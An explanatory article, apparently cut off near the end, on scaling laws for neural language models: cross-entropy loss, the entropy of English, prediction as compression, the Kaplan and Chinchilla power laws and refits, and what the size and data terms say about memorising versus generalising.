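# Scaling laws for neural language models, and what they imply about memorising and generalising

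## What a language model learns and how its loss is measured

Scaling laws for neural language models are formulas that relate how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain them by training many models and fitting curves to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known early set. The formulas have no term for memory, but people often read them as evidence that a bigger model stores more and that its training text determines what it can produce. Checking that interpretation requires some definitions.

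### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Kaplan and colleagues used a list of 50,257 tokens, and in their web text a token averaged 4.3 characters. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. To write text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

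The probabilities come out of a long calculation, and the adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters. They start out random. During training, a program runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody types in grammar rules or facts. Whatever the model has of either at this stage, it has because it helped with the next token. (Companies usually train a chatbot further, on instructions and ratings, but the scaling laws here concern the first stage.)

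N stands for the number of parameters. Every model includes a lookup table, the embeddings, that turns each token into a row of numbers, and Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N. The omission hardly matters for a large model. With 48 layers and rows 1,600 numbers wide, their formula gives about 1.47 billion parameters outside the embeddings, compared with 80 million in the token table. It matters much more for a small model. With 2 layers and rows 128 numbers wide, there are 0.4 million parameters outside the embeddings and 6.4 million in the table. Anyone comparing two scaling laws therefore has to check which count each one uses.

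D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues collected about 22.9 billion tokens of web text and kept 660 million of them out of training to use as test text. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. Their standard run made 250,000 updates on about half a million tokens each, or roughly six epochs. Repeated passes through the same text do not increase D.

A model that trains on the same text repeatedly can overfit, which means it learns incidental details of that text, such as a typo or somebody's phone number, that don't help it predict other text. Its error on the training text keeps falling while its error on the test text stalls and then rises. A common remedy is to stop training when the test error stops improving. With the full dataset, Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of overfitting except possibly in their largest models. When they cut the dataset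 by a factor of 1,024, to about 20 million tokens, an epoch lasted only 40 updates and overfitting set in very early.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" tested its models mainly on text from the same source as their training text. A good score therefore shows only that the models generalise to new documents of a familiar kind.

### Cross-entropy loss

Suppose the next token in the test text is "harbour", and the model gave it a probability of 1/8. The model's loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits in base 2, or 2.08 nats with natural logarithms. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) explains that the base of the logarithm sets the unit. Multiplying a loss in bits by about 0.693 converts it to nats.

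A probability of 1/2 for the right token would have given a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits, or 10.8 nats, on every token. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss and training pushes models to hedge.

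The logarithm is there because the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the costs simply add up. The loss L is their average over a test text of n tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log Q(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here Q is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. This average, taken over everything the source of the text might produce, is called cross-entropy. A lower cross-entropy means better predictions.

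### The part of the loss no model can remove

Even a perfect predictor would pay something, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what a novelist will put after "She opened the". Shannon's approach was to treat text as the output of a random source, with some true probability P for each possible next token x. The expected cost of predicting with Q when the truth is P then splits in two. Adding and subtracting log P inside the sum gives

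$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;+\; \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when Q equals P.

If a source continues a sentence with "door" half the time, "window" a quarter of the time and "letter" a quarter of the time, the entropy of the next word is 1.5 bits. A model that assigns probabilities of 1/4 to "door", 1/4 to "window" and 1/2 to "letter" has an average loss of 1.75 bits. More training could remove the extra 0.25 bits, but no model can average less than 1.5 bits on this source.

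Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the two parts the irreducible loss, written E from here on, and the reducible loss. The split is exact, but nobody has P, so researchers fit a curve to the losses of many models and take E to be the level at which the curve would flatten out. Henighan and colleagues pointed out that treating this level as the entropy assumes that an infinitely large transformer (the standard model design), with unlimited data, would match the source exactly. They got sensible values of E for images but no meaningful estimate for language, even with the largest models of 2020.

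In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess the next letter of a book. From the pattern of right and wrong guesses, he estimated the entropy of printed English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the guesser knew the previous 100 letters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a modern model's loss as 2.56 nats per token, or about 1 bit per character at three to four characters per token. This agrees with Shannon's estimate, but a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy.

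The bound also depends on how much preceding text the predictor gets. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss per character at different distances into a document. On web text it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. On poetry it was higher and did seem to level off. So E is probably best treated as specific to a kind of text, a tokenisation and a context length, rather than as a constant of English.

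The floor also applies only to the average loss on text the model has not seen. A model that had memorised its training file could have a loss per token close to zero on that file, well below the entropy of the source. Scaling laws therefore use test loss, and a training loss far below the test loss suggests memorising.

### Prediction as compression

The better a reader can predict a text, the less of it has to be stored or sent. Shannon studied this link before neural language models existed. In one of his 1951 experiments, a subject guessed a passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 letters right. Each correctly guessed letter can be replaced with a dash without losing information, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could fill in every dash.

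Arithmetic coding does the same job with probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four letters "AIXI". The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the sender keeps that share of the stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each symbol multiplies the interval's width by its probability. At the end, the sender transmits a binary fraction just long enough to identify the final interval, and a receiver with the same model retraces the steps to recover the text. Each halving of the interval takes one more bit, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits, which is exactly its loss in bits. The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's total loss on the text, plus a bit or two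 of overhead for the whole message, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, to compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size. Gzip, a common compression program, reduced them to 32.3 per cent. But decompressing the text also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and compressed text together are about 140 times the size of the original text. When the team included the parameters in the compressed size for small models, they found that each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

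Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of that 8.3 per cent may come from recalling particular articles and some from a general grasp of English. The length of the file can't separate the two, because a bit saved by reciting an article counts the same as a bit saved by knowing grammar. How much a model has memorised therefore cannot be determined from loss alone.

### Power laws

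In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. If the reducible loss were $A/N^{0.5}$, for some constant A, then four times the parameters would halve it, whether that meant going from one million to four million or from one billion to four billion. For a general exponent α, taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - E) = \log A - \alpha \log N$$

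This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law is therefore straight on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, and researchers usually recognise one by that straight line. Shannon printed an example from English, in which the frequencies of words plotted against their rank on such a graph fall roughly on a line of slope −1. The most common word, "the", makes up 7.1 per cent of words in English text, and the second most common, "of", makes up 3.4 per cent.

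The exponents in scaling laws are much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, N. At that value, doubling N reduces the loss by about 5 per cent, and halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns that a wrong value of E distorts the fitted exponent, and that a power law does not by itself identify the mechanism that produces it. Several quite different processes could produce the same power law.

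### The two-part interpretation

A common form of scaling law puts size and data together:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experimental results. One term shrinks as the model grows, and the other as the amount of training data grows. This suggests an interpretation in which the number of parameters governs how much a model can store, and the distribution of its training data (how often each kind of text, fact or task occurs) governs the range of what it produces.

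The step is short, but it adds a good deal that the formula doesn't contain. The interpretation needs five premises.

1. **Size and data limit the loss separately.** The formula has this built in, and there is theory behind it: *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the reducible error into error from estimating with finite data and error from approximating with a finite model. Whether real models keep the two apart so neatly is a matter for measurement.

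2. **The size limit is a storage limit.** The vocabulary encourages this. Zhao calls a model that is too small for its data "capacity-limited", and Kaplan and colleagues use the same phrase. But a small model might also fail because it can't carry out the calculation a good prediction needs. A child can know every times table and still be unable to do long multiplication.

3. **Storage is proportional to parameters.** Twice the parameters should hold twice the information. For that to be true there has to be a figure for bits per parameter that stays about the same from small models to large ones. A falling loss curve doesn't supply one.

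4. **A model short of storage must generalise.** The thought is that when the training text contains more than fits, the model has to find patterns that cover many cases at once. It is a natural thought, and compression makes it more appealing. The trouble is that a model has another way to cope with a shortage, which is to do badly on whatever is rare.

5. **The data fix the range of outputs.** In a weak sense this is nearly true by definition, since a model with no reducible loss would produce text with exactly the source's probabilities. The stronger claim is that a model can do nothing its training data didn't contain, and there are early reasons for doubt. Chinchilla trained primarily on text, yet Delétang and colleagues found that it compressed patches of greyscale photographs to less than half their size, where PNG, a format designed for images, managed only 58.5 per cent.

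## The power laws Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020

The formula behind the two-part interpretation adds a size term to a data term. It was developed from one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI in January 2020, in which the effects of size and data are less cleanly separated. Many of today's intuitions about scale come from their experiments, including the idea that a small model lacks capacity.

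Earlier papers had reported similar power laws. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports power laws relating error to the amount of training data in several fields. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicts error from model size and data size together, using a formula that Kaplan and colleagues considered similar to theirs. The 2017 work had found that data must grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found the reverse, which soon affected how the company trained GPT-3.

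### The experiments

The training text, WebText2, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team kept a page only if its link had at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for posts), as a rough sign that somebody had found it interesting or useful. That left 20.3 million documents. The team trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most models processed up to 1,024 tokens at once.

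A transformer passes each token's row of numbers through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of the row is its width. In each layer, one part (attention) lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and has about 4 × width² parameters. Another part transforms each token's row on its own, and has about 8 × width². This gives

$$N \approx 12 \times \text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$$

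Running a model with N parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations. Training takes three times as many, about 6N per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter. The team measured computation in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Kaplan and colleagues limited one resource at a time. To test model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until more training had almost stopped helping. To test data, they trained a single design with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller subsets, and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. To test compute, they found the model size that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

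### Three power laws

The results fitted three formulas, with the loss in nats per token and the compute C in petaflop-days:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The big constants have no deep meaning. The first is just the number of parameters at which the formula would reach a loss of 1 nat, and a different list of tokens would change it. The exponents matter more:

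| What grows | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies the loss by | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (C) | 0.050 | 0.97 | about 1,000,000 times |

By the first formula, a model with a million parameters has a loss of 4.0 nats and a model with 1.5 billion has a loss of 2.3 nats. A loss of 4.0 nats is equivalent to always giving the right token a probability of about 1/55, and a loss of 2.3 nats is equivalent to always giving it 1/10. So 1,500 times as many parameters raise that probability by a factor of between five and six.

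The raw measurements for compute gave an exponent of 0.057. A batch is the text a model processes between one update and the next, and most runs used batches of about half a million tokens. Batches that large waste computation early in training, when the loss is high. Correcting for this gives an exponent of 0.050, which Kaplan and colleagues recommended for predictions.

None of the three formulas includes an irreducible loss, so taken literally they imply that the loss would eventually reach zero. The team knew this was impossible but saw no sign of their curves flattening. Leaving the term out makes the exponents smaller. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute when they fit no irreducible loss. In one case it describes, adding the term raised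 the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120. The parameter exponent of 0.076 is therefore not comparable with the α in the additive formula, even though both describe how loss changes with the number of parameters.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The trend with model size held less well. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against parameters for DeepMind's Gopher family, and the lines are roughly straight from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but the full-size Gopher departs from the line on many of the test texts. Either it had too little training or the power law bends at that scale.

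### Depth and width

Using a single number for size works only if the arrangement of a model's parameters has little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by changing the shape of their models while holding N fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, were far from the trend.

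Still, with an exponent of 0.076, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 50 per cent more parameters. Shape matters little across a range of sizes that spans a factor of two million, but it could easily determine which of two similar models is better.

Later work mostly favours depth. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently beat a 9-layer model with the same 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters. In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models with 3 to 80 layers. They found that deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, but took longer to train on typical open-source software. They called the literature on model shape extensive but somewhat inconclusive, which seems fair.

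Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth might matter so little because a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones whose errors partly cancel out. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this by measuring the angle through which each layer turns the row of numbers representing a token. In Pythia-410m, an openly available model, the middle layers turned the row by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and in deeper models each turn was smaller. If the layers built up meaning in stages, the rows for easy tokens should have settled in the earlier layers, but hardly any did.

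Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla training runs. The depth term was roughly proportional to 1/depth. In their account, width limits how well a model can represent things, and depth limits how well it can transform those representations. If they are right, the "size limit" combines the limits from width and depth, and only the width limit resembles a lack of storage.

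The type of network matters too. Kaplan and colleagues trained some LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At equal N, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones. They had just as many parameters for storing information, so they presumably had trouble using a long stretch of preceding text.

### Size and data together

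To cover cases where both size and data are limited, the team proposed a joint formula:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Fitting the combined law to all the runs at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. These differ slightly from the values in the separate laws.

They chose this form on three principles. First, changing the token list should only multiply every loss by a constant, which N_c and D_c can absorb. Second, the formula should turn into L(N) when data are unlimited and into L(D) when the model is unlimited. Setting D to infinity removes the second term, and the inner and outer exponents then multiply to give (N_c/N) to the power α_N. Third, when there is plenty of data, the extra loss from having a finite amount should shrink in proportion to 1/D. They reasoned that overfitting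 comes from noise in the sample, whose variance falls as 1/D. This third principle explains why N has an inner exponent and D has none. It is also the least certain, and they wrote that they would not be very confident of it without the measurements.

The overfitting penalty is the fraction by which a model's loss exceeds what the same model would achieve with unlimited data:

$$\frac{L(N,D)}{L(N,\infty)} - 1 = \left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D} - 1$$

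With the fitted constants, the formula gives these losses in nats per token, with the penalty in brackets:

| Parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.86 (4%) | 2.77 (0.4%) | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.62 (13%) | 2.37 (2%) | 2.32 |

When trained on 2.2 billion tokens, the billion-parameter model does no better than a 200-million-parameter model would with unlimited data. It still beats the 100-million-parameter model in every column. A penalty in this formula reduces the benefit of extra parameters but never makes them harmful.

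The table also shows that the effect of model size depends on the amount of data. Going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the loss by 0.40 nats with 22 billion tokens, but by only 0.24 nats with 2.2 billion. Under the additive formula, the two reductions would be equal. The original law therefore contradicts the first premise of the two-part interpretation, which is that size and data limit the loss separately.

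In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) examined 404 training runs and found that the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. This held throughout the range they examined, and the change was mostly in the direction the 2020 formula implies. When they put an outer exponent back into the additive formula, its prediction errors fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The 2020 formula itself has fared less well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, predicted runs with other ratios worse than the additive formula did. In some of those fits the constants stayed at their starting values, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But the 2020 formula also ties its exponents together, while Videau and colleagues left theirs free.

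How much data does a model need, then? In the joint formula, the penalty depends only on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up about 0.02 apart in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues used that as their threshold for negligible overfitting. This led to the rule

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$$

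A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly what the team had. A model with a hundred billion parameters needs about 690 billion, so the requirement drops from 23 tokens per parameter to 7.

The penalty also depends on the training settings. The OpenAI team used 10 per cent dropout, which switches off a random tenth of a network's internal signals at each update to discourage overfitting. They did not adjust it for model or dataset size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on just 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, which the joint formula doesn't allow. They then tuned weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual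 amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards a projected limit of 3.43 nats.

Kim and colleagues got the loss below even that limit of 3.43 by combining the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters and trained on the same 200 million tokens. So L(D) describes how much one way of training can get out of D tokens, and a better way can get more. This weakens the case for reading the data term as a fixed property of the text.

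### Why they advised spending mostly on size

Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues called this sample efficiency, and found that it improved by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest model and a very large one. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) later tested factual knowledge and found the advantage mainly in facts that are rare in the training text, with less difference between model sizes on common facts. The improvement in sample efficiency is hard to explain if parameters are simply storage, because extra storage would let a model hold more without helping it learn more from each token.

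When data are plentiful, the loss after S updates roughly followed

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Here S is the number of updates a run would need with very large batches. The exponent on S is ten times the exponent on N, so the training term shrinks quickly, and further updates then barely lower the loss. With a fixed budget, a bigger model gets fewer updates, and the loss is lowest when the training term is about a tenth of the size term. The best use of the budget is therefore to stop training while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level that model would eventually reach.

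Lowering the loss by 5 per cent means lowering both terms by 5 per cent, which takes nearly twice as many parameters but only about 7 per cent more updates. Batches should grow as well, so the amount of text rises somewhat faster than the number of updates. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and recommended that anyone with ten times the compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. They calculated that this approach would reach a given loss with 65 per cent less compute than training a smaller model almost to convergence.

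OpenAI followed this analysis when it trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites the analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann recommended increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate instead. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of small models and its exclusion of embeddings from parameter counts.

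### A contradiction, and a conjecture about the entropy of language

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. If the recommended amount of text grows only as C^0.27, then L(D) falls as roughly C^−0.03, while L(C) falls faster, as C^−0.05. Since L(D) is the lowest loss any model can reach with that much text, the compute law must eventually predict a loss below that limit.

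Their fitted constants show where this happens. At 1 petaflop-day, the compute law predicts a loss of 2.66 nats per token, above the data law's lower limit of 2.12. At 10,000 petaflop-days, both give about 1.7. At a million petaflop-days, the compute law predicts 1.33, below the data law's limit of 1.49. The team put the crossing at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

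At least one law must fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

At 4.3 characters per token, 1.7 nats is 0.57 bits per character, which is just below the bottom of Shannon's range and so not an absurd figure. The reasoning behind it is weaker, because two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, as Henighan and colleagues pointed out later in 2020. They found the same kind of crossing with small images, for which they could estimate the irreducible loss. The lines still crossed after they subtracted that loss, so the crossing for images is above the entropy. This counts against treating the crossing for language as the entropy.

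Henighan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, as a plausible hypothesis that they did not test. A small model needs several passes through a text to learn all it can from it, while a larger model comes closer to doing so in a single pass. Part of the improvement with compute comes from larger models learning more in each pass, and this has to end once a single pass is enough. The compute curve would then bend and follow L(D).

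There are other reasons to doubt the conjecture. Scheibner and colleagues saw no plateau in web text as the context grew, and on one account of text they considered, any floor would have to be below half a bit per character. The crossing also depends on how compute is divided between model size and data. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, as the 2022 revision recommends, L(D) falls as about C^−0.048, nearly as fast as the compute law, and the two curves cross only at a far larger compute. So the contradiction probably came more from the earlier advice on dividing compute than from a property of English.

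Models also approached the crossing sooner than expected. Kaplan and colleagues described it as many orders of magnitude away, but within months, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, counting six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a third of the compute at which they predicted the crossing.

### Loss, capacity and memory

Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, not memorisation. They did not check whether a model could recite its training text, and they gave no figure for bits per parameter.

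Kaplan and colleagues use "capacity-limited" when discussing the joint formula, to mean that the loss of a model of fixed size will stay above the entropy of text however much data it gets. An appendix also uses "capacity" to explain why models that could see only 8 tokens at a time beat the largest ordinary models at predicting the first few tokens of a passage. It suggests that the short-context models could use all their capacity for those tokens. Capacity in that sense must include skill at short-range prediction as well as stored facts. Performance also depended on more than N, since transformers that reused their parameters did slightly better at equal N by doing more computation.

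The team also had no theory of why the laws held and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Limited storage capacity is one possible explanation for L(N), but their experiments don't favour it over others.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained models with 300 million parameters on subsets of their training data of various sizes, and recorded both training loss and test loss. The gap between the two was much larger than the amount by which the limited data raised test loss. Such a gap is a sign of memorising, so a model can apparently memorise a good deal of its training text while losing much less of its ability to predict new text.

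## How the laws were revised, and what the size and data terms mean

By early 2022 several companies had followed OpenAI's advice to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that such models were far too large for the compute used to train them. The additive formula behind the two-part interpretation also comes from this paper.

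### Three estimates of the best split

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they included embedding parameters in N. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split, which is the combination of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

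One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss then forms a valley, because a small model soon gains little from more text and a very large one gets through too little text before the budget runs out. The bottom of the valley is the best size. Finally, they fitted the additive formula to the final losses of all the runs:

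$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the formula. Kaplan and colleagues had found C^0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute requires about three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

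To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, and scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material, so the Pile results could overstate its advantage. They also compared only this one pair of models at large scale.

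### Why the 2020 advice was different

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a shorter run with a schedule to match. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation.

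The learning-rate schedule is probably not the main reason the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws differ. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* describes five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.49 when the parameter count included embeddings and as C^0.74 when it excluded them. Changing from one learning-rate schedule per model to several raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts a change in the opposite direction.

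The way parameters are counted matters because the embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth grows along with it. In small models, the non-embedding part therefore grows much faster than the total. The embedding and non-embedding parts are equal at around 10 million non-embedding parameters, well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. In the paper's calculation, applying their way of counting and their range of sizes to DeepMind's own law gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Tomer Porian and colleagues, who repeated the 2020 experiments at a larger scale in a parallel study, also found that the counting was the largest cause of the discrepancy. They attributed the rest to a warm-up period that was too long for small models and to incompletely tuned settings.

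### Epoch AI's refit

In the 2022 results, the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but the other two methods implied about 20, which is the ratio the team used.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, found the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five runs with very little text per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula again.

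| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original fit had two mistakes. The paper printed β as 0.28 when the team's value was 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. The fitting program also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made further improvements look too small to pursue. DeepMind's team confirmed this. Stopping early also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow range for an exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

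The refitted formula agrees with the other two methods and gives about 20 tokens per parameter. But for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the fit.

### What each term measures

As D grows without limit, B/D^β goes to zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. The size term, A/N^α, is therefore the part of the reducible loss that would remain if a model with N parameters had infinite data. Likewise, the data term, B/D^β, is the part that would remain if an infinitely large model were trained on D tokens.

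Hoffmann and colleagues gave a more exact definition. Let f* be the perfect predictor of the text, f_N the best predictor that any transformer with N parameters could be, and f the model that training actually produces. The loss of f then splits exactly into three parts:

$$L(f) = L(f^*) + \big[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big] + \big[L(f) - L(f_N)\big]$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, which E estimates. The size term estimates the gap in loss between f_N, the best possible transformer with N parameters, and a perfect predictor. Nobody has trained f_N, so this estimate is extrapolated from models that perform worse than it. The gap covers every reason f_N falls short of a perfect predictor, including too little capacity to store facts and too little to work things out.

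The data term, B/D^β, combines the effects of having a finite sample of text with the effects of unfinished training. DeepMind's runs went through their text less than once, so more tokens also meant more updates, and the formula doesn't separate the two effects. Extra passes over the same text might reduce some of the loss from this term, which fits with the much lower losses Kim and colleagues got from a fixed 200 million tokens.

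D is also only a count. The formula has no variable for the kind of text, which can affect the loss only through the fitted constants. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on other datasets, the best model size grew as C^0.50 for web text and C^0.53 for computer code. The similarity is reassuring for anyone planning a training run, but it isn't evidence about the range of outputs. The second half of the two-part interpretation, about the data distribution, therefore needs other evidence.

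With the refitted constants, the formula gives these values in nats per token:

| Parameters and tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion and 300 billion (Gopher) | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 8 billion and 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

Gopher falls short mostly because it had too little training. The last row uses the size and token count of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. It shouldn't be taken as a prediction of that model's actual loss, because Meta used different text and a different token list. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, the model is far above the rule of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may choose to spend more on training to get a smaller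 one.

### How far data can make up for size

The third model in the table uses about 22 per cent more training compute than Chinchilla but has a higher predicted loss. By this formula, even unlimited text would reduce its loss only to 1.99, which is still higher than Chinchilla's.

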